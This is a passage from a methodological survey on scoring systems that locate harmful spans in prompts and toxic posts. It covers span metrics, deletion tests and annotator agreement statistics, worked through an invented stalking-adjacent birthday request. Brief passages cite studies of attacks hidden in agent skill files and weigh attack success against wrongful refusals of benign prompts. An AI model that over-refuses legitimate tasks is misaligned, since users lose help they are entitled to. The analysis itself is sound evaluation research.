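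Language models and people both disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is acceptable. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), five language models judged whether chatbot replies complied with rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution. For 20 of the 56 rules, more than half of the conversations had at least one dissenting model. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 123 people who had rated the safety of a chatbot's replies. Some had misunderstood the task and marked a safe reply as unsafe because the *user* had said something harmful. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, and the instructions didn't clearly say whether that was good enough. Oesterling and colleagues add that resolving such an ambiguity often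 means choosing between values, so it can be hard to separate unclear wording from a real difference of opinion.

Defenders of written policies can reply that designers can reduce the room for interpretation, even if they can't eliminate it. According to *CoPE* (2025), a paper on a content-labelling model, companies generally write policies for their frontline moderators that leave as little as possible to individual judgment. He et al. also showed that rewording helps. Their original rule said that a response must "respect" everyone's privacy, reputation, property rights and so on, and they changed this to "not infringe upon". They had a model apply each version under 12 different reading strategies and measured disagreement with entropy, which is 0 if all the readings give the same verdict and 1 if they split evenly. Entropy fell from 0.345 with the original wording to 0.096 with the revised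 one.

That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the readers were all one model given 12 sets of instructions, and because a rule that hardly any response breaks will produce agreement even if the rule is bad. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues supports the reply better, since it involved people, and detailed guidelines raised their agreement from a kappa of 0.15 to 0.78.

The objection still applies where a policy doesn't settle the case. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators applied the same written guidelines to posts from the social network Bluesky. In a random sample, they disagreed on 31 posts. They settled 21 of these by discussion, which also improved the guidelines, and a third annotator decided the other 10. With the improved guidelines, the two still disagreed on 283 posts in the subsets that were closer to violating the rules,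 and the third annotator decided all of them. Some of these disagreements were presumably slips. In the others, the guidelines may not have contained an answer, in which case the overruled label was not an error. Marking such cases as rulings in the dataset would be more honest and would let users check how much of a system's score depends on them.

### How a wrong prompt label spoils the spans

Consider a version of the birthday request in which the fourth annotator's guess is true:

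> My ex sent me these photos as a puzzle and invited me over. Write her a birthday poem, work out her new address from the photos, and book a restaurant nearby.

Under the policy above, this prompt is safe because it shows that the ex has agreed. But suppose it is labelled "harmful", perhaps because it came from a collection of stalking requests and the designers labelled each prompt by its source, as Piano and colleagues did for REMEDy. The annotators must then mark its harmful span. A marks "work out her new address from the photos", B marks only "her new address", and C marks A's words plus the restaurant. If the key keeps every word that at least two of them marked, it contains A's eight words.

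All eight are false targets. A system that reads the first sentence and correctly marks nothing is scored as if it had missed the harm, while a system that marks any clause asking for somebody's address gets full credit. The error doesn't show up in annotator agreement, because all three annotators marked "her new address". Adding more annotators with the same instructions would only make the answer key look more reliable.

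The opposite mistake is to label a harmful request harmless, which leaves no harmful text marked in the answer key. This happens with any HateXplain post wrongly labelled normal. If the original birthday request were mislabelled this way, a system that correctly marked the address clause would be charged with a false alarm.

The AIMS comparison suggests how common false targets could be among borderline prompts. If about half of its prompts were originally labelled harmful, then the 12.3% of all prompts that the students changed from harmful to safe make up roughly a quarter of that half. In a span dataset built on the original labels, a system that classified prompts as the students did would find nothing to mark in about a quarter of the supposedly harmful prompts, even if it placed every boundary perfectly. Ordinary prompts would have fewer such cases, and some of the students' labels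 are open to dispute. Even so, designers could catch many false targets with little extra work by letting annotators reject a prompt's label before they mark spans.

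## Scoring a located span: precision, recall and overlap

Suppose everyone agrees that the birthday request is harmful and accepts A's marking, words 8 to 15, as the answer key. A system's score still depends on the formula used to compare its marks with those eight words. A system that marks only "her new address" can get a perfect score, a middling one or zero.

### Four measures of overlap

Let *S* be the set of words the system marked and *K* the set of words in the key. *S* ∩ *K* contains the words in both, *S* ∪ *K* contains the words in either, and vertical bars around a set mean the number of words in it.

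Precision = |*S* ∩ *K*| / |*S*|

Recall = |*S* ∩ *K*| / |*K*|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

IoU = |*S* ∩ *K*| / |*S* ∪ *K*|

Extra words lower precision and missing words lower recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower one. Intersection over union (IoU) falls with both kinds of error. For a single pair of markings, F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two always rank predictions in the same order. The table shows scores for four predictions against A's eight words.

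| Marked text | Words | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her new address" | 10–12 | 1.00 | 0.375 | 0.55 | 0.375 |
| "from these photos" | 13–15 | 1.00 | 0.375 | 0.55 | 0.375 |
| The address clause and the booking | 8–20 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| The whole request | 1–20 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

The first two rows have identical scores, even though "from these photos" leaves out what the user wants, because the formulas count words without regard to meaning. The last row is more worrying because a system that marks the entire request, including the poem, has located nothing, yet its F1 is slightly higher than that of a system that gives annotator B's answer.

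Under exact matching, all four predictions score zero. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduced *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. They considered exact matching too harsh, because an extra token makes the match fail but usually doesn't change the meaning.

Scores also depend on the unit of counting. Counting characters instead of words changes little here, giving an F1 of 0.53 for "her new address" and 0.74 for the longer marking. If we counted sentences, all four predictions would match the key perfectly, because the birthday request is a single sentence. Coarse units are common where texts are long. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), a paper on attacks hidden in the instruction files that AI agents load, cuts each file into blocks such as headings, paragraphs and bullets, and treats every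 block that an attack touches as malicious. A high score on such units is evidence that a system can find the right paragraph, but not that it can separate two requests within a sentence.

When keys are short, a single word can change a word-level score substantially. According to *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), a competitor's report, the toxic spans in that competition's data average 2.29 words. If a key has two words and a system marks only one of them, its F1 is 0.67. If it marks both plus one extra word, its F1 is 0.80. An annotator's decision to include or omit "you" before an insult can therefore change the score on that comment by a fifth or more.

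### When a span counts as found

The third common scheme gives no partial credit within a span. A predicted span matches a span in the key if their IoU exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted spans that match one in the key, and recall is the share of key spans that match a predicted one.

Mathew and colleagues took the threshold for HateXplain from ERASER, for which DeYoung and colleagues had borrowed the measure from computer vision. In that field, the box a detector draws around an object in a photograph is correct if it overlaps the reference box by more than half. The threshold is deliberately lenient because it's somewhat subjective where the box around a person with outstretched arms should end. Leniency makes sense for text as well, since it's also somewhat subjective whether a harmful span begins at "work" or at "her". But neither ERASER nor HateXplain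 explains why the threshold for text should be half, and DeYoung and colleagues expressly don't claim that their measures are the best ones.

For an eight-word key, the rule is stricter about missing words than about extra ones. A span inside the key needs at least five of the eight words to pass, while a span that contains the whole key can have up to 15 words, seven of them extra. So B, who is five words short, fails, but C, who is five words over, passes. At a threshold of 0.1, both pass, but so do "from these photos" and the whole request, so a threshold that low hardly tests location.

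Word-level and span-level scores can also differ because of how a system divides the words it marks into spans. Suppose it outputs "work out", "her new address" and "from these photos" as three separate spans. Its word-level F1 is 1 because it marked exactly the right words, but its span-level F1 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 is 0 because none of the three spans has an IoU above 0.375.

Gaps of this kind are large in practice. On HateXplain, the model whose marks best matched the workers' highlights had a token-level F1 of 0.506 but a span-level F1 of 0.222. The two measures can also rank systems differently. DeYoung and colleagues tested two versions of one model on film reviews. The version trained on people's marks scored 0.124 at span level and 0.285 at token level, while the version trained only on each review's overall label scored 0.012 and 0.322. The second version may have marked more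 of the right words but scattered them. The span-level result is probably more relevant for a system that has to separate one task from another in a mixed prompt, since scattered words don't identify which task to decline.

### Choices that move the headline figure

A published figure is an average over many prompts, and there are two common ways to calculate it. Suppose a test set has two prompts. In the birthday request, the system marks "her new address". In the other, it perfectly marks a 300-word harmful document. Averaging the two F1 scores gives 0.77, while pooling all the words before calculating F1 gives 0.99, because the long document has far more words than the short clause. Averaging by prompt is the better choice for mixed prompts, where the harmful part may be short and each user matters equally. The SemEval competition also averaged by post (Kotyushev, Glazkova and Morozov,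 2021, *MIPT-NSU-UTMN at SemEval-2021 Task 5*).

Some prompts have an empty key, which makes recall undefined because its formula divides by zero. For these prompts, *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues, 2023) uses the competition's rule, under which a system scores 1 if it also marks nothing and 0 if it marks even a single character.

When a post's key is empty, a system scores 1 if it marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything, and this rule can have a large effect on the average score. By Schouten and colleagues' count, 19.7% of the posts in the competition's test set have an empty key, compared with about 6% in the training set. A system that never marked anything would therefore score 0.197, and a system that marked something in every post could not exceed 0.803. The winning team scored 0.708. Kotyushev and colleagues, who came 27th, noticed that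 their model often marked text in posts with an empty key. In one such post, it marked the word "asshole" and scored zero. The teams in 26th and 28th place were 0.0002 apart. With 2,000 test posts, changing one post's score from 0 to 1 moves the average by 0.0005, so a different decision about whether a single key should be empty could have reordered them.

Some blanks occur because raters considered the whole post toxic. *ToxCCIn* (Xiang, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2021) attributes 528 blanks to that judgment. A system that marked such a post in full would match the raters' judgment exactly but score zero.

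Researchers must also decide how to score nested spans. Suppose the key contains A's clause as the harmful act and, inside it, "her new address" as the target. A system marks only the clause. If the scorer merges the key into one set of words, F1 is 1. If it treats the two spans separately and applies the 0.5 threshold, the system has found one of two, and F1 is 0.67. At a threshold of 0.1, the clause also overlaps enough with the target to match it, so F1 returns to 1 unless the scorer compares labels or lets each prediction match only once. Researchers should state which of these rules they used, because readers can't work it out from the score.

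The largest difference in Schouten and colleagues' results comes from whether a system has to decide for itself which texts are harmful. In the *ToxicOracle* setting, they assumed that each text's overall toxicity was already known, so only the score on toxic texts matters. In the *ToxicInferred* setting, a classifier first judged each text, and the system marked nothing in texts judged non-toxic. The table gives scores out of 100 for BERT, an older language model that they trained to mark spans.

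| Dataset | Setting | Toxic texts | Non-toxic texts | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | ToxicOracle | 74.9 | 12.3 | 21.1 |
| HateXplain | ToxicInferred | 59.5 | 81.5 | 68.7 |
| SemEval | ToxicOracle | 64.4 | 51.0 | 56.9 |
| SemEval | ToxicInferred | 63.9 | 94.8 | 76.4 |

Non-toxic texts have an empty key, so the score on them is the percentage of them that the system left unmarked. On HateXplain, without the classifier, BERT marked something in almost 88% of the non-toxic posts. Adding the classifier prevented most of these errors, but it also stopped BERT from marking toxic posts that the classifier wrongly judged non-toxic, which lowered the score on toxic texts by 15.4 points. On SemEval, the same step lowered that score by half a point. The non-toxic SemEval comments were probably easier to recognise, since the researchers drew them at random from comments that most raters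 considered non-toxic, whereas HateXplain's non-toxic posts came from a search for hateful and offensive terms.

The combined score depends on which mean is used. Schouten and colleagues use a harmonic mean, which turns 74.9 and 12.3 into 21.1, while an ordinary average would give 43.6. They did not tune the ToxicOracle systems for non-toxic texts, so 21.1 is not a fair estimate of what BERT could do. The comparison still matters for interpreting other results, because a test set of only harmful prompts measures an easier task than that of a deployed guard model, which has to process every prompt without being told which ones are harmful.

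Some of the errors counted in all these scores may be mistakes in the ground-truth labels. Schouten and colleagues examined 450 wrong predictions by systems tuned on one of two datasets, HateXplain or SemEval, and tested on the other. They found doubtful labels in 40.9% of the HateXplain errors and 23.5% of the SemEval errors. *You Only Prompt Once* (2023) reports a similar check on toxic spans, in which three annotators had to agree on the cause of each error. They attributed 47% of the wrong predictions to problematic ground-truth labels. These percentages may be too high, because the researchers were reviewing labels that had counted against methods they were testing. They also leave out predictions that were scored as correct because they matched a doubtful label. Even so, a large share of the system errors these scores record is open to dispute.

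### What the two errors cost

F1 gives missed and extra words equal weight, but their consequences differ. If a system misses harmful text, a model may carry out the harmful part of the request. If it marks too much, the user loses legitimate help, as with the restaurant booking under C's marking. A weighted F score lets researchers state how much worse one error is than the other:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

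A missed word counts β² times as much as an extra one. At β = 2 it counts four times as much, and at β = 0.5 a quarter as much. Switching between these two values reverses the ranking of B's and C's markings.

| Marked text | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "her new address" | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| The address clause and the booking | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| The whole request | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

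How much weight to give recall relative to precision depends on what happens to the marked text. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, a first model picks the most suspicious blocks of a file, and a second model judges only those. Recall should count for more in this setup, because the second model never receives a malicious block that the first leaves out, while an extra block only adds work and some distraction. Recall should count for less if the system deletes the marked text and a user is waiting for the rest.

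*Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measures a related trade-off in a defence that hides part of the prompt from the model. Raising the hidden share from 60% to 100% cut the success rate of attacks from 77.9% to 26.5%, but increased refusals on a set of benign prompts from 13.2% to 17.0%. The 51.4-point drop and the 3.8-point rise apply to different groups of users, so the net effect depends on how common attacks are. If fewer than about 7% of prompts were attacks, the extra wrongful refusals would outnumber the extra attacks stopped. Real benign prompts may trigger fewer refusals than this test set does, which would lower that break-even point. The right balance also depends on how harmful each attack is, so an operator that fears a few catastrophic requests could reasonably accept many extra refusals.

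Whatever the value of β, an F score treats all words as equally important. B missed five words, but a model would respond to B's marking much as it would to A's. Yet at β = 2, B ranks below a system that marks everything and so denies the user both the poem and the booking. Scoring tasks rather than words would work better for mixed prompts. The key would list the poem and the booking as tasks to do and the address search as one to decline, and the scorer would report how many of each the system handled correctly. B would get full marks, C would lose one legitimate task, and the system that marked everything would lose two. Annotators would still disagree about whether the booking is legitimate, but the score would no longer depend on whether the span includes "from these photos".

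### Deletion tests

Another approach needs no reference span. The tester deletes the words the system marked and checks whether the rest of the request is still harmful. A's marking would probably pass, since deleting it leaves only the poem and the booking.

DeYoung and colleagues use two measures of this kind. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that a model assigns to its own verdict on the full text *x*, and let *r* be the marked words.

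Comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

Sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

High comprehensiveness means the model's confidence drops when the marked words are removed. Despite its name, sufficiency is better when low, because the marked words alone then produce nearly the same prediction. In the following invented example, a guard model gives the full birthday request a 0.90 probability of being harmful and an empty prompt 0.05.

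| Marked text | Probability without it | Probability with only it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's clause | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| "her new address" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| The clause and the booking | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| The whole request | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.00 |

B scores badly on sufficiency because its three words are harmless on their own. The whole request scores best on both measures, although selecting all of it doesn't show where the harmful part is.

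Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, found that the spans people mark, called human rationales, often do poorly on these tests. They used six datasets and four kinds of model. With RoBERTa, their most accurate model, comprehensiveness was only between 0.3 and 0.5. Human rationales were also less sufficient for RoBERTa than for simpler models on five of the six datasets. Scores kept changing during training even after the model's accuracy had settled. A deletion score therefore depends on both the span and the model, and it isn't comparable between models without adjustment.

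Some of the low scores reflect incomplete marking. In one Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, the annotator highlighted only one. With that attack removed, the other was enough for the model to reach the same verdict, so comprehensiveness was 0.001. A mixed prompt that asked for the ex's address in one clause and her daily schedule in another would cause the same problem, because deleting either clause leaves a harmful request.

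The model's default behavior can also raise or lower scores. RoBERTa predicted "no attack" for an empty text, so an empty rationale for a harmless comment was scored as perfectly sufficient. Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing each score with the change in probability from removing all the text, which is 0.85 in the invented example. Dividing A's comprehensiveness by that amount gives 0.88, and dividing B's gives 0.59. The correction doesn't penalize excess text, since marking the whole request now scores a perfect 1. To detect excess text, they propose removing random words from the marked span and measuring how quickly its sufficiency worsens. If it hardly changes, many of the words were irrelevant or redundant.

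Deletion also produces odd text. Without "her new address", the birthday request is left with the incomplete instruction "work out from these photos", and a guard trained on ordinary prompts may react to the broken sentence as much as to the missing harm. Carton and colleagues found that training a model on rationales alone, so that it was familiar with fragments, improved its accuracy on them in four of the six datasets.

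When a tester checks a model's response instead of a probability, chance also affects the result. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) reports a careful test of this kind, though its "harmful" spans make a model's answers less accurate, not unsafe. The researchers reran the last turn of 30 conversations with and without each of 111 spans. Deletion changed accuracy by at least 0.25 for 16 spans, but repeated runs suggested that about 9 would have done so by chance. A safety tester who deleted each span once and sampled one response could easily mistake noise for a located harm. The paper also shows why deletion success needs a check on what remains. Its method removed all seven spans labelled harmful, but one version kept only 5 of 66 tested spans and another kept none.

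DeYoung and colleagues designed their measures to identify which words a model relied on, and a model can rely on the wrong ones. If a guard reacts mainly to "my ex", deleting those words from the poem clause will greatly reduce its confidence but leave the request for an address intact. On HateXplain, the model with the highest comprehensiveness, 0.500, had a token-level F1 of 0.452. The model that best matched people's highlights had a comprehensiveness of only 0.281. Mathew and colleagues ran these tests on the five tokens that each model weighted most, because workers had highlighted about five per post. Researchers still use HateXplain to compare explanations, for example in *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026).

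One clear advantage of deletion tests over an answer key is that they can accept several answers. In the version of the request where the harm comes from combining an ex, a location and a plan to be nearby, removing any one of the three might make the request harmless, so the test would accept each of those markings. To check for excessive marking, a tester could restore the deleted clauses one at a time. If the request stays harmless with the booking restored, C marked too much. C would answer that the booking still serves a plan to turn up near the ex, and the tester would need a person or a guard model to classify the request. A guard model's output would depend on the labels in its training data, so the dispute about C's marking would remain.

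## How closely annotators agree on harmful spans

Researchers who publish a span dataset usually report how closely the annotators' marks matched before combining them. For A, B and C, that figure could be 0.37 or 0.55, depending only on how much harmless text surrounds the part they disagree about. Even measures designed for spans rank the three pairs of annotators in different orders.

### Kappa counted word by word

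Cohen's kappa is calculated from a list of items that both annotators labelled. For spans, the simplest list is the words of the text, each labelled 1 if the annotator marked it and 0 if not. A and B gave the same label to 15 of the 20 words in the birthday request (both marked three and neither marked 12), so their observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.75. A marked 40% of the words and B marked 15%, so their expected agreement by chance is 0.40 × 0.15 + 0.60 × 0.85 = 0.57. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) = 0.42. A and C also agree on 15 words, but their chance agreement is lower, at 0.47, so their kappa is 0.53.

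Now suppose the user pastes in 180 words of happy memories as material for the poem, and no annotator marks any of them. Every kappa rises, even though the annotators still mark the same words as before.

| Pair | Words both marked | Words only one marked | Kappa, 20 words | Kappa, 200 words | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 5 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| A and C | 8 | 5 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
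| B and C | 3 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Mean | | | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The last column gives F1, using one annotator's spans as the system's output and the other's as the answer key. Swapping the annotators swaps precision and recall but doesn't change F1. Adding the memories to the prompt doesn't change F1 either, because F1 doesn't count words that neither annotator marked.

Kappa is F1 corrected for chance overlap. If A's eight marks and B's three fell on random words of the short request, they would share 1.2 words on average, for an F1 of 0.218. Correcting the actual F1 of 0.545 for this gives a kappa of (0.545 − 0.218) / (1 − 0.218) = 0.42. In the long request, random marks would share only 0.12 words on average, so the correction barely changes F1.

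The general result follows from writing kappa in terms of four counts. Let *a* be the number of words both annotators marked, *b* the number only the first marked, *c* the number only the second marked, and *d* the number neither marked.

κ = 2(*ad* − *bc*) / [(*a* + *b*)(*b* + *d*) + (*a* + *c*)(*c* + *d*)]

As *d* grows, the terms without *d* in the formula for kappa become negligible. The *d* in the remaining terms cancels, leaving 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*), which is F1. Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005) made this point in a paper on information retrieval. Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, demonstrates it with counts of 227, 31 and 50 for *a*, *b* and *c*. Kappa is 0.675 when *d* is 192 and rises towards the F1 of 0.849 as *d* increases to about 40,000.

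Another argument for using F1 is practical, since *d* may be unknowable. Nobody can count the web pages that two searches both failed to return. As Evans explains, the same problem arises in a text of fixed length if the items are spans, because annotators can divide the text differently, so there is no definite number of spans that both declined to mark. Counting words avoids this, but then the figure depends on how much harmless text the researchers included.

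F1 has the opposite weakness. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a comparison of kappa-like statistics, objects that F1 ignores agreement on unmarked items. The paper's suggested neutral value of about 0.5, instead of 0, is usually far too high for spans. Two people who each mark a random 4% of the words in a long prompt can expect an F1 of about 0.04, so an F1 of 0.5 on such prompts reflects a good deal of real agreement. On a short request where both mark most of the words, an F1 of 0.5 could reflect no real agreement. Researchers can resolve this by publishing F1 together with the share of words each annotator marked, so that readers can calculate kappa.

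### What counts as a small difference

Word-by-word kappa treats a text as a bag of separate decisions, but annotators mark stretches of text. Several measures try to respect that. They share the form of Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average difference between annotators' marks on the same text, and Dₑ is the average difference expected by chance. The measures differ in how they calculate the difference between two marks.

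In *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, Passonneau (2006) treats each annotator's marks as a set. The MASI distance between two sets is 1 − J × M, where J is their IoU. M is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but neither contains the other, and 0 if they share nothing. For A and B, the distance is 1 − 0.375 × 2/3 = 0.75.

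Krippendorff developed versions of alpha for *unitizing*, in which annotators decide where each unit of a continuous text begins and ends. The first, from 1995, calculates the difference between two annotators' spans by adding the squared distance between their starting points to the squared distance between their end points. If one annotator marks a span where the other marks nothing, the difference is the square of the span's length. Later versions compare the lengths of the overlaps between different annotators' spans.

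The gamma measure, which Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier introduced in 2015, first pairs up the spans to be compared. *The Agreement Measure γcat* (Mathet, 2017) describes this as aligning spans that the annotators probably intended to express the same thing, choosing the alignment with the lowest total difference. In its usual form, the positional difference between two aligned spans is the distance between their starts plus the distance between their ends, divided by their combined length and then squared. For overlapping spans, this equals (1 − F1)². An unpaired span usually counts as a difference of 1. To estimate chance agreement, the software repeatedly reshuffles the annotations at random and aligns them again.

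The table applies each definition of difference to the birthday request. Its values are comparable only within a column, and none has yet been corrected for chance.

| Marks compared | MASI distance | Krippendorff's 1995 difference | Gamma's positional difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.75 | 13 | 0.21 |
| A and C | 0.59 | 25 | 0.06 |
| B and C | 0.85 | 68 | 0.39 |
| A, and A's span moved one word later | 0.74 | 2 | 0.02 |
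| A, and no mark at all | 1.00 | 64 | 1.00 |

MASI penalizes small shifts heavily. Moving A's span one word later lowers agreement almost as much as cutting it down to B's three words, because the moved span neither contains the original nor lies inside it. The other two measures barely penalize the same shift, which is more sensible if the starting word is a matter of convention. MASI's heavy penalty makes more sense for sets of separate items, such as the content units of a summary, for which Passonneau used it.

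Of the three measures, only the 1995 one places A closer to B than to C. This matches the practical consequences, since only C's marking would make the user lose the restaurant booking, but the match is accidental. B omits two words at one end of the span and three at the other (2² + 3² = 13), while C adds five words at one end (5² = 25). If B had omitted five words at one end, the two differences would be equal.

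Long spans also dominate measures based on length. Mathet gives the example of two annotators who agree on how to categorise "Barack Hussein Obama II" but disagree about "Obama". Their agreement is 50% if each span counts once, and 80% if spans are weighted by their number of words. Counting spans is usually better for mixed prompts, because a three-word request can be as dangerous as a page of text, and a measure based on length could hide that one annotator missed it.

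Gamma also suits prompts because it can handle nested spans and, unlike a word count, reflects how annotators divide the words into spans. If A marks the address clause as one span and another annotator marks it as three, two of the three are unmatched. Whether that penalty is fair depends on whether the guidelines asked for one span per harmful task.

A low gamma does not show whether annotators put spans in different places or put them in the same place and labelled them differently. Mathet proposed a companion measure, γcat, that assesses only the labels of aligned spans. It estimates how well the annotators would have agreed if they had received the spans in advance. If both figures were published for a scheme that labels harmful acts and their targets separately, its designers could tell whether to rewrite the boundary rule or the label definitions.

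### Agreement in three datasets

In *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) combined five older collections of online comments and machine-written statements, including Toxic Spans and HateXplain. They hired six undergraduates, trained them in three rounds and had them relabel 11,498 texts. The students first identified the social group each text targeted, then decided whether the text was toxic. Only three of the six were still available for the last task, marking spans. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.66 for target group, 0.56 for toxicity and 0.55 for spans, using MASI distance for the spans.

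The last two figures are close, but they can't be used to compare how well people agree on where the toxicity is with how well they agree on whether there is any. MASI gives partial credit, while the toxicity figure doesn't. The students also marked spans only in texts already labelled toxic, after settling doubtful cases by majority vote, so most of the disagreement about toxicity had been removed beforehand.

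An alpha of 0.55 can reflect small or large disagreements, depending on how many words annotators mark. If marks from two unrelated texts hardly ever coincide, Dₑ is close to 1 and the average distance between annotators is about 0.45. Annotators who always marked eight-word spans would have an average distance of 0.42 if they disagreed in every text about whether to include the first word, and about nothing else. To reach 0.45, annotators who marked single words would have to choose different words in almost half of the texts.

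TRuST is closer to the second case. Annotators marked either individual words or the entire sentence. The median span is one word long, although this statistic appears to leave out the whole-sentence marks, which make up a third of the cases. Under MASI, one word and a 15-word sentence that contains it are 0.96 apart, so two annotators who found the same insult could be scored as disagreeing almost completely because one of them thought it made the whole sentence toxic. Some of the gap between 0.55 and 1 probably comes from this choice between word and sentence, which the guidelines could settle. The rest would reflect disagreement about which words are toxic, which is harder to remove.

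Agreement was much higher in two other datasets. *ToxiSpanSE* (Sarker, Sultana and colleagues, 2023) used comments that software developers write when reviewing each other's code. Two of the researchers, a woman and a man, independently marked the toxic words in 3,757 comments that an earlier project had labelled toxic. They followed that project's rubric and reached an alpha of 0.81.

*MUTEX* (Arshad, Saleem and Hussain, 2026) introduced a dataset of 14,342 Urdu texts from social media, news sites and YouTube, 54% of them toxic. Annotators tagged each word as the beginning of a toxic span, inside one or outside one. In "John has a disgusting mindset", "disgusting" is the beginning and "mindset" is inside. Agreement between annotators was 0.82 by Cohen's kappa and 0.81 by Krippendorff's alpha.

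### Why the figures differ

Sarker and colleagues chose alpha over kappa because alpha can take partial overlap into account, but the choice made little difference to their result. They counted each of 84,951 tokens as either the same or different, and with two raters and no missing labels, alpha then works almost exactly like kappa. Partially overlapping spans got credit because agreement was counted token by token, which kappa would also have allowed.

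Even so, the choice of measure can't explain most of the gap between ToxiSpanSE and TRuST. ToxiSpanSE's two raters differed at least partly on 928 comments and marked the other 75% identically. In the worst case, where they chose completely different words on all 928, the average MASI distance would be only 0.25. Alpha with MASI, the measure TRuST uses, would then be about 0.75 if marks from unrelated comments rarely coincide, so the raters would still have agreed much more closely than TRuST's students.

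The amount of unmarked text can't explain the high figures either. Adding unmarked words raises kappa and this version of alpha towards F1, but never above it. If the two raters' alpha was 0.81, their pooled F1 was therefore at least 0.81.

Adjudication, in which annotators or a third person settle disagreements, would raise any agreement figure calculated afterwards. ToxiSpanSE's raters discussed their 928 conflicts only after the researchers had computed alpha. Arshad and colleagues report that adjudication reduced variation between annotators by about 15%, but they are less clear about whether they calculated their kappa of 0.82 before or after it. If they calculated it afterwards, and variation means disagreement beyond chance, the original kappa would have been about 0.79. That difference is small, so adjudication is unlikely to be the main reason for the high agreement.

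TRuST's students also had detailed instructions and three rounds of practice, so training alone doesn't explain the difference between the projects. But ToxiSpanSE's raters were members of the research team and used a rubric written for the comments they were labeling. They probably shared many unwritten assumptions about what counts as toxic in a code review. That would make their labels consistent, but it also makes 0.81 a poor estimate of how closely two careful strangers would agree.

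Agreement seems to depend most on the text being annotated. The examples in ToxiSpanSE are remarks such as "Yeah that sucked, fixed done", where "sucked" is the only candidate. The Urdu posts average seven to nine tokens, usually with one dense toxic span and less than 30% of the tokens marked, so annotators have little room to disagree. Explicit words are common in TRuST too, where 7,065 spans reduce to only 1,334 different strings after stemming. However, one of its sources, ToxiGen, focuses on implicit hate, where the insult may not be in any particular words. With only three datasets that differ in several ways at once, this comparison can't show how much each difference contributes.

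Both of the high figures fall in the range that their papers call "almost perfect" agreement. Even so, the ToxiSpanSE raters marked a quarter of the comments differently, so a system that copied one rater exactly would score 75% against the other under exact matching. The best model in the paper has an F1 of 0.88 for toxic tokens, measured against the final labels. This score does not show that the model locates toxicity more reliably than a person, because the model learned from those labels, which include compromises the two raters reached by discussion, and was also tested on comments without any toxic words.

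High agreement between annotators doesn't guarantee a high system score. The best model for the Urdu data has a token-level F1 of only 0.60, although the annotators' kappa was 0.82. If that kappa applies to the test texts, disagreement between annotators can explain only part of the model's errors.

Passonneau argues that how much agreement is enough depends on what people will use the data for. She recommends comparing agreement with an independent assessment of the annotations. For harm localization, that assessment could be whether a model does the same thing when it acts on each annotator's marks. Word-level kappa fails this test on the birthday request, because it is lower for A and B (0.42), whose marks lead to the same help for the user, than for A and C (0.53), whose marks lead to different help. A designer who discarded the pair with the lower kappa would remove the less important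 disagreement.

### Differences between social groups

Annotators may agree on a text's label but highlight different words as the reason, and some of those differences may be related to the annotators' social groups. To investigate this, Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, recruited people in six groups, which combined two age bands with three ethnicities (Black, Latino and White). After exclusions, 744 annotators each worked on about ten texts. The texts were product reviews, sentences from film reviews and common-sense questions, not harmful content.

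Each text went to six people, one from each group. Annotators chose a label and then highlighted the words that supported it, so unlike some of HateXplain's workers, they never had to explain another person's choice. The researchers compared highlights only where all six people had chosen the same label, to separate disagreement about reasons from disagreement about labels. That left 209 of 480 product reviews, 152 of 263 film sentences and 161 of 500 questions.

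One question asks where you would find people standing in a line outside, and the agreed answer might be a bus depot. The researchers point out that one person could base that answer on "people standing", another on "a line outside" and a third on both. The instructions for these questions told annotators to mark each word whose removal would make them less confident, which is a deletion test performed by a person. Agreement on the highlights was still lower than for the product reviews.

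White annotators' highlights were on average closer to those of other groups, as measured by token-level F1, and young Black annotators' highlights were further away, especially on the reviews. Differences in how much each group highlighted may explain part of this. On film reviews, young Black annotators marked 25.1% of the words, the smallest share of any group, while young White annotators marked 32.7%. Even if young White annotators had marked every word that young Black annotators did, F1 between the two groups could not exceed about 0.87. This explanation is less convincing for the product reviews, where young Black annotators marked 32.5% of the words, close to the overall average of 31.9%.

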